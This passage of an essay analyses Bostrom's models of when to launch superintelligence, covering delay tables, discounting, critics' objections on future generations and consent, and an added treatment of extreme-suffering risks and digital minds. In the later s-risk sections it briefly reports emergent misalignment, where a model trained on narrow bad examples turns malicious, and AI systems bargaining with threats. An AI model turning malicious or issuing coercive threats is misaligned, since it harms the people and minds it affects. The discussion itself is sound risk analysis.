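| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the initial risk is high and progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

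The model's rule is to launch when the risk falls to a set level, not after a set number of years. The risk will be lower next year, which answers one reader's worry that people who consulted the model then would get the same advice as people who consult it now, and so would wait forever. Bostrom worries about endless postponement for a different reason. The people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, so each new group would have a selfish reason to wait a few more decades.

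### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then makes three changes to how the model values years of life.

He first discounts the future by 3% a year, because many people care less about the distant future. The 40 expected years then count as about 18, and the 1,400 as about 33. Next, he supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good.

The third change allows for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this caution with the formula that Weitzman used for consumption, but applies it to a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years. He sets the curvature, which measures how quickly extra years lose value, at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. At that value, a person would refuse the coin flip, but would accept it if winning multiplied her remaining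 life by more than about two and a half.

Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. The second column, calculated from Bostrom's formulas, gives the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. The other columns give the best delay if the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Limit if the choice is now or never | Delay at 20% initial risk | Delay at 50% | Delay at 80% |
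| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life also twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Curvature of 0.26 as well | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom emphasises that his results stay broadly the same under these changes. The delays do, never moving by more than about five years here, but discounting alone cuts the limit from 97% to 44%. The famous 97% figure depends on giving full weight to years that people would live many centuries from now.

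Several readers called the model's life expectancy of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate a point. But the exact figure hardly matters if future years are discounted at 3%, because even an endless life would then count as only 33.3 years, compared with 32.6 for a life expectancy of 1,400.

Caution makes little difference. Raising the curvature to 0.35, the top of Bostrom's range, lengthens the delay from 8.4 years to 9.0. With the curvature at 0.26, the cautious decision-maker in the last row still launches when the chance of killing everyone is 18% to 21%.

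This is partly because a curvature of 0.26 is mild. At 1 or above, the formula would assign a value of minus infinity to a total of zero years, as Weitzman's does to zero consumption, and launching immediately would be unacceptable however small the risk. Buchak's risk-weighted utility has a more moderate effect, lowering the original limit from 97% to about 83% when *r*(*q*) = *q*².

### A pause just before the launch

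Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once a superintelligent system exists, followed by diminishing returns. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will still apply. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research.

In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk is 20% today, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once the system is ready. The best pause is 1.3 years if today's risk is 50%, and five years if it is 95%.

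Bostrom also asks what we should do if we could speed up development, and he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario, with a risk of 20% or 50% today, it would be best to have the system ready immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Skipping the slow early research loses some safety, but the most productive period of research comes sooner and fewer people die before the launch.

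A pause also allows time for testing. Bostrom models a crude test that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk of causing a catastrophe. Developers launch early if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

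The best timing also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from a failed launch and may die before a later launch. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

He is wary of government-imposed pauses, which could push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He finds it less risky for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he says any such lead is currently a few months at most, shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his model.

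### Growth against extinction

Bostrom's models are about longer lives, while the economist Charles Jones considered faster economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. The planner should accept much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

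A simplified example shows why. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow at a continuous rate of 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. The planner wants to maximize the expected value of life once the AI has stopped. As in Weitzman's model, *η* measures how fast extra consumption loses value.

If *η* is 1, each year of growth adds 0.1 to the value of a year of life. At the start, a year of life is worth 6, so a 1% risk of death means an expected loss of 0.06. This is less than the gain, so the planner should continue. The expected loss grows as life gets better. After 40 years, a year of life is worth 10 and the expected loss reaches 0.1, so the planner should stop. If *η* is 2 or 3, each further rise in consumption adds less than the one before, and the planner stops much sooner.

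| *η* | Run the AI for | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction | Highest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption | Highest risk worth taking for twice as many years of life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% | any risk below 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 | 4% | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 | 2% | 8% | 50% |

The last two columns concern a single gamble. If *η* is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a modest risk. But each extra year of life is worth as much as the years people already have, so doubling the number of years doubles the total value, whatever *η* is.

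People could also value their thousandth year of life less than their fiftieth, but that requires a separate curvature, which Bostrom sets at 0.26. So people who disagree about whether to risk extinction for growth might still agree about risking it for longer lives. It matters a great deal which of these benefits superintelligence would bring.

Jones had reached a related conclusion in 2016, that it can make sense for a rich society to slow its growth for the sake of safety. This is because extra consumption adds less to people's lives as societies get richer, while an extra year of life remains valuable.

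### Leaving out future generations

Most of Bostrom's critics object that he ignores everyone who might live later. The commenter habryka said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and that this might have led to extinction long ago.

Bostrom replied that governments act more as if only their current citizens mattered than as if everyone who might ever live mattered equally. They spend far less on climate change and nuclear waste than on services for people today, and they leave debts to later generations. But habryka pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. That seems right, since a politician who neglects the year 2100 would still be horrified to learn that nobody would be alive then.

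Another reader defended Bostrom's focus by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues. When asked in the most straightforward way, people in the survey didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. The reader thought most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. But even a fairly small concern for the future can change the answer.

One commenter recalculated the model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to help future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting eight months maximizes a person's own life expectancy, at 1,120 years. Those willing to give up 10% would wait 11 years and could still expect to live for 1,008. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

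If only humanity's survival matters, the wait is even longer. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping us out each year, and a successful launch would end those dangers. With the same rate of safety progress, we should wait until the risk from launching is slightly below 1%. Starting from 20%, that would take about 29 years, and in Bostrom's model about half the people alive today would die before the launch. The interests of present and future people therefore conflict, and changing the discount rate or the curvature doesn't remove the conflict.

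Concern for the future doesn't rule out all risk. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles, so spreading safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely. A technique that lowers the risk to a level a selfish developer would accept could lead to a launch that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

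### What else people want

The model leaves out everything people alive today care about besides how long and how pleasantly they live. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit commented that people also want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end, and that some want to live in a world they understand.

In the paper, Bostrom thinks concerns for family roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. He told Kulveit that AI could help people understand the world better, and that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk. That last answer doesn't quite work, because if people alive today want humanity to continue, a person-affecting view that counts people's preferences should include that wish.

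The benefits might also not reach everyone. If only a few thousand billionaires could afford the treatments, average life expectancy would hardly change, and almost any risk of extinction would be too high. Bostrom says wider questions about who gains from the technology fall outside his paper, but his figure of 1,400 years assumes the treatments reach practically everyone.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

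Medicine might find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence. Fewer people would then die during a delay. If ordinary medicine gave people another 200 years on average, we would wait under Bostrom's rule until the risk fell to about 4% instead of 19%. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, the best delay would rise from eight months to nearly 16 years.

Bostrom considers a variation in which the system is ready but people already die at the rate he expects after a successful launch. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if he also halves the discount rate. A reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail.

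Bostrom replied that research on ageing has been slow and that new treatments would take time to reach the whole world. AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he sees as another reason to delay any pause until late in development. He added that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could undo the benefit of a long wait, even if humanity eventually recovered. But he agreed that if people became safe both individually and collectively, a person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

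These replies don't estimate what medicine could achieve on its own. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether the short delays in Bostrom's main tables or the longer ones in his variation are closer to the truth.

### Consent, and the use of the result

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in these tables. If you asked them what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, he thinks most wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was mad. Someone could reply that they misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström finds it unattractively paternalistic to take a 95% risk of killing everyone in order to give them longer lives.

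Häggström is also shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Surgeons normally need a patient's consent, however good the odds, and launching superintelligence would be like operating on billions of people. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even Häggström thinks might be too much. He suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

Bostrom hasn't answered Häggström directly in the comments, but he did reply when Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. He said that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. In the same way, we can study the consequences of launching at different times regardless of who should decide. This defends the analysis, but it also means that even a correct calculation wouldn't entitle a company to launch.

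Häggström most fears that policymakers and AI executives will treat Bostrom's paper as a reason to hurry. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for the conclusions others will draw. Kulveit likewise predicted that people would quote the slogan about harbours and forget the assumptions. Bostrom called this plausible and said he has no particular talent for staying on message.

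The critics have a point about the abstract's first sentence, which says that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette but doesn't add that this holds only if we set future generations aside. Failed surgery kills one patient, while human extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born.

### Death as the worst outcome

These calculations, including the critics' versions, assume that nothing worse than death can happen. In Bostrom's simple model, a failed launch gives everyone zero further years, so an average person can lose at most the 40 years she expected to have. In the growth example, people who go extinct lose the value of the lives they would have led. Including future generations makes the loss far larger, but the bad outcome is still worth zero, as it was when extinction replaced hell in the utopia gamble.

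Even someone who gives extreme suffering absolute priority could therefore accept the arithmetic for the outcomes it includes. Her objection would be that it leaves some out. A commenter called cousin_it raised this objection, pointing out that a launch might also leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude.

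## Launching superintelligence when the danger includes extreme suffering

Being trapped for centuries in the kind of servitude cousin_it described could be worse than being dead. We can include such a fate in the simple go/no-go model by adding one more outcome. This extension is ours, not Bostrom's.

Suppose that launching has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a chance *h* of a fate as bad as *D* good years are good. Otherwise everyone can expect 1,400 good years. Launching is better than never launching when

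(0.9 − *h*) × 1,400 − *h* × *D* > 40

so *D* has to be below 1,220/*h* − 1,400. The last column below assumes that the fate would also last 1,400 years, and shows how many good years a single year of it could cancel out before launching became the worse choice.

| Chance of the fate (*h*) | *D* must be below | Good years cancelled by each year of the fate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 120,600 | 86 |
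| 1 in 10,000 | about 12.2 million | about 8,700 |
| 1 in a million | about 1.22 billion | about 871,000 |

Many people would launch on these terms. Participants in a study by Caviola and colleagues wanted roughly three happy people for every tortured one. If each year of the fate cancels out three good years, *D* is 4,200, and launching is better when *h* is below about 22%.

But the fate might last much longer than 1,400 years, because that figure assumes that people still die in accidents, and whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep their victims from dying at all. If it lasted a million years, the same three-to-one ratio would lower the limit on *h* to about 1 in 2,460.

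Discounting makes this danger look smaller. At 3% a year, an eternity of agony counts as only 33.3 years of it. If a year of agony is three times as bad as a good year is good, that eternity cancels out just 100 good years, and launching is better whenever *h* is below about 8%. Discounting made people more cautious in the death-only model, but here it makes eternal torment count as barely worse than 1,400 years of it, which seems a good reason not to discount agony this way.

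As with deaths, *h* can also be the expected share of people who experience extreme suffering. The model treats a launch with a one-in-a-million chance of extreme suffering for everyone the same as one certain to cause it for 8,000 of the world's eight billion people.

On a lexical view, no finite *D* represents the fate. If never launching carried no risk of that fate, someone with this view would refuse to launch whenever *h* was above zero, however many lives the launch would save.

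### Never launching carries the danger too

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that going without superintelligence also carries risks. The paper's examples are mostly disease, ageing and other threats to survival, but the point also applies to torture. Governments torture prisoners today, a permanent dictatorship could arise without superintelligence, and a ban could fail and leave the launch to someone worse.

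Let *g* be the chance that people suffer the same fate if we decide not to launch. Launching is then better when

(0.9 − *h*) × 1,400 − *h* × *D* > (1 − *g*) × 40 − *g* × *D*

The table keeps *h* at 1% and varies *g*.

| Chance of the fate without a launch (*g*) | Expected value favours launching if *D* is below | Lexical view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 120,600 | Don't launch |
| 0.5% | about 241,000 | Don't launch |
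| 0.9% | about 1.2 million | Don't launch |
| 1% | any number | Launch, because the chances are equal and people live longer |
| 1.1% | any number | Launch |

A person who wants to refuse all risk of extreme suffering can do so only in the first row. In the other rows, a lexical view implies that she should take the smaller risk.

A finite *D* can have nearly the same effect. Vinding points out that a view can be lexical in practice without being lexical in theory if extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild suffering that could physically exist. Someone who sets *D* at 10^30 would decide by the difference between *h* and *g* unless it was smaller than about 1 in 10^27.

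Events unrelated to the launch can therefore change whether a lexical view favours it. Suppose a company could launch now with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extreme suffering. If it holds back, there is a 2% chance that a fanatical regime will launch later, and a 1-in-10 chance that the regime would then build something like hell. Holding back carries a 1-in-500 chance of extreme suffering, so a lexical view favours launching. If an international agreement cuts the regime's chance of launching to 0.5%, the risk from holding back falls to 1 in 2,000, and the same view opposes the launch.

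If the possible hells differ in size, she has to compare the expected number of victims. Suppose that without superintelligence, a million people a year would suffer extremely for the next century, or 100 million in total. A launch would prevent all that suffering but might create a hell with a trillion victims. If the chance of that hell is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of victims from launching is a billion, and she should refuse. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected number is ten million, and she should launch.

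Making a launch less deadly can even make it worse by her standards. Suppose the fate occurs in 1% of the cases where humanity survives. A launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone then has a 0.5% chance of leading to the fate, and one with a 10% chance of killing everyone has a 0.9% chance. If death would be painless in either case, she should prefer the deadlier launch. The less deadly launch has the higher expected value unless *D* is above 138,600.

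That example assumes that safety research does nothing to prevent extreme suffering, which may be false. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* argues that getting AI to do what people intend is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing astronomical suffering. Whether a safer launch is also a better one depends on what would cause the suffering.

### Conflict and cruelty

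Researchers usually divide s-risks by cause. Suffering can be agential (somebody inflicts it deliberately), incidental (it is a by-product of something else), or natural, like the suffering of wild animals. Launching a superintelligence could lead to all three, but most s-risk research on AI concerns the first two.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, calls conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor, and gives the example of an escalating war between great powers with advanced technology. Part of the reason is that one side might threaten something horrific to get its way, then carry out the threat if bargaining fails.

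The Center on Long-Term Risk is looking for ways to make failed bargaining less destructive. It studies "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how two parties bargain that leave both at least as well off as they would otherwise be. For instance, two AI systems might agree beforehand to replace their threats with harmless substitutes. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center's researchers have started drafting policies on this for AI companies.

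Fanatics make such agreements harder to reach. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that people tend to believe a fanatic's threats more than his promises, and that he may see any compromise as a betrayal. It also argues that the worst futures may come from an AI that faithfully does what a fanatical or malevolent person wants. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, but with superintelligence, a ruler like them might not die, and might never face a successful revolt.

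In the essay's survey, support for creating an eternal hell was 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and lower in the US, the UK and Pakistan. People who wanted such a hell tended to score higher on a test of sadism, though the correlation was only 0.25. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in the six countries and kept 1,084 for the analysis. They warn that many participants answered inconsistently, and that people may not mean what they say about abstract hypotheticals. The survey is therefore poor evidence that anyone would build a hell, but it gives some reason not to assume that nobody would want to.

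Fanatics could cause astronomical suffering without ruling everyone. The essay suggests that they might permanently control 1% of the reachable universe while other powers decided that stopping them wasn't worth it, as countries today have decided about North Korea.

An AI might also become malicious without anyone intending it. Researchers have found that a language model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour can start to act maliciously in unrelated situations, which they call emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to that work and is now testing whether training AI on zero-sum games makes it spiteful. The emergent misalignment finding shows how malice could arise by accident, but it is far from showing that a superintelligence would torture anyone.

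### Digital minds

The other main worry is about computer systems that can feel. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a future in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work under terrible conditions. This could happen without malice if their owners didn't know or care that they suffered.

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts in early 2025 whether and when digital minds would be created. On average, the experts put the chance that they ever would be at 73%. The median estimates were 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Many also expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. Assuming the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median expert thought that within five years such minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

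About 20% of those who answered expected the welfare of digital minds to be negative overall after ten years, while most expected it to be neutral or positive. The pessimists mentioned mistreatment, tedious work, a lack of legal protection, and training that might be painful. The optimists thought that developers could design digital minds to be happy, and that happy ones might work and sell better.

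Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Another reason for caution about the 20% is that the question was about net welfare, and a population can be happy overall while millions of its members are in agony. Someone with a lexical view would want to know how many experts expect *any* extreme suffering, and that figure could be much higher.

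A launch wouldn't have to include digital minds. The experts leaned slightly towards thinking a moratorium until 2040 on creating them would be good. But the median expert expected people to create only 37% of these minds on purpose, so a ban on deliberate creation might miss most of them.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside digital minds, along with other considerations it calls "arcane". The paper's person-affecting view would in any case leave out digital minds that exist only because of the launch. But many people drawn to such views accept what philosophers call the Asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable being is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Suffering digital minds would then count against a launch, and happy ones wouldn't count in its favour.

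### Too likely to ignore

None of these researchers offers a reliable probability for astronomical suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk says only that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. People who think we may ignore small enough chances could therefore still ignore these risks.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that the chance of astronomical suffering is too large to ignore. There are many separate routes to it, so ruling one out leaves the rest. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for example, factory farming on other planets or permanent dictatorships could still cause it. Cruelty and indifference have already caused suffering on an enormous scale, new technology keeps adding ways to cause it, and future populations could be far larger than today's.

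If there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance, the chance that at least one leads there is about 1%. If each has a 1-in-a-trillion chance, the total is only 1 in 100 billion. We can't infer how likely any route is from the number of routes. The routes also aren't fully independent, since a single event, such as a fanatical regime gaining control of superintelligence, could make several of them possible at once.

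I find the argument persuasive against treating the total as less than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues' work on flawed safety arguments suggests that it would take extraordinary evidence to be that confident about something so poorly understood. But the argument doesn't help us choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, and that choice changes the highest acceptable *D* by a factor of about 10,000.

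Someone with a lexical view cares less about the total risk of extreme suffering than about whether launching superintelligence would raise or lower it. Even specialists find this hard to judge. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still developing ways to check whether its own projects would reduce s-risks or make them worse. If it is unsure about projects designed to reduce s-risks, nobody can be very confident about the effect of launching superintelligence.

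### Agony for some and benefits for others

The calculations so far add up good and bad outcomes regardless of who gets them. A separate objection is that it may be wrong to impose a risk of agony on some people to benefit others, even at good odds.

Knutsson argues that imposing a risk is worse when the possible harm is extreme, when the person at risk hasn't agreed to it, or when someone else would get the benefit, especially if that someone is the one deciding. It is also worse when the benefit is "pure", meaning that it doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, we may be right to put pedestrians at slightly greater risk by driving an injured stranger to hospital a little too fast if this spares the stranger chronic pain, but we couldn't justify the same risk to make someone's pleasure more intense.

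This objection has limited force when the people at risk are alive today. They haven't consented to a launch, but each of them would benefit if it went well. Avoiding illness and death isn't a pure benefit either.

The objection to this gamble is much stronger when the people at risk don't exist yet. Knutsson points out that utopia and hell would probably contain different individuals, so each future person wouldn't be facing a gamble between the two with excellent odds. If hell came about, its victims would never have had a chance of utopia, and the people who would have enjoyed utopia would never exist. He also finds it selfish for a group to secure its own survival by exposing later generations to a risk of great harm. In Bostrom's model, people alive today gain centuries of life, and if the launch creates digital minds, those minds could bear much of the danger.

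A critic could reply that this argument would also rule out having children, since any child might one day suffer terribly and no child agrees to be born. Knutsson accepts part of this, and describes not creating anyone as an exceptionally effective way to spare them disaster. Most people think having children is usually fine, so they will either reject his standard or say that parents may take a small risk for a child who will probably be glad to be alive. The second answer doesn't justify the launch if those who suffer and those who benefit are different individuals.

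Häggström's proposal to ask the world's population first would only partly meet the objection. People might well vote cautiously. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey of 14,866 people in which minimising suffering was the most popular goal for a future civilisation, ranked first by about a third. But future victims couldn't vote, and a majority can't consent on behalf of the people it puts at risk.

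The objection can also lead to a different answer than a lexical view does. In the example of the company and the fanatical regime, holding back carried twice the risk that launching did, so a lexical view favoured the launch. Someone who cares about consent can say that the company would impose the smaller risk by launching, but would only fail to prevent the larger one by holding back. This distinction would be little comfort to a future victim of the regime. Knutsson thinks that some omissions may not count as imposing a risk, or may count less, though his analysis doesn't depend on this.

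### Toast and Russian roulette

If imposing any risk of agony without consent is wrong, ordinary life is full of wrongdoing. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Burning to death is agonising, but making toast doesn't violate the neighbour's rights.

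It would be too narrow to say that people have a right only against risks above some limit, such as 1 in 500,000. Suppose someone takes 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, puts one bullet in one of them, picks a gun at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. The chance of killing the stranger is only 1 in 600,000, yet we would be entitled to stop the shooter by force.

Huemer's objection that spreading a risk over more people can make it seem acceptable also applies to a limit on each person's risk. Under the limit of 1 in 500,000, a launch that gave each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of agony would violate nobody's rights, but we would expect about 8,000 victims.

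The philosopher David McCarthy, whose view Smith discusses, concludes that imposing any risk, however small, infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. For example, you may take a drug that belongs to someone else if you will die without it and there is no time to ask. McCarthy's view seems to fit the launch fairly well, because saving people from ageing and disease is a serious reason. The developers would still have to show that it was serious enough to justify the danger to everyone else.

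The toast example is a problem for McCarthy because wanting toast is a trivial reason, and if it can justify infringing a neighbour's right, the right can't be worth much. He also has to explain why making toast is acceptable when the nearly harmless game of Russian roulette isn't. He suggests that the player intends to impose a risk, while the person making toast only foresees one.

Smith doubts that intentions explain it. Suppose a man's toaster is broken and someone offers him a slice of toast if he will fire one of the 100,000 revolvers at his neighbour. He only wants the toast, but accepting would be hardly any better than firing it for fun. If that is right, AI developers can't defend a launch by saying they never meant to endanger anyone.

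Smith applies the same test of abnormality here as to the drive to the pharmacy. He considers whether the bad outcome would need a special explanation, as a fatal fire from making toast would and a bullet from a randomly chosen gun wouldn't. It is hard to say which of these a disastrous launch would resemble. If developers released a system they didn't fully understand into a world of rival powers, some of them cruel, the extreme suffering that followed might not need much explanation.

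Ordinary risks also differ from the launch in who benefits. Neighbours who make toast put each other in slight danger, but they all benefit from being able to make it. A digital mind created to do miserable work would get none of the extra centuries of human life, and it might have no way to refuse.
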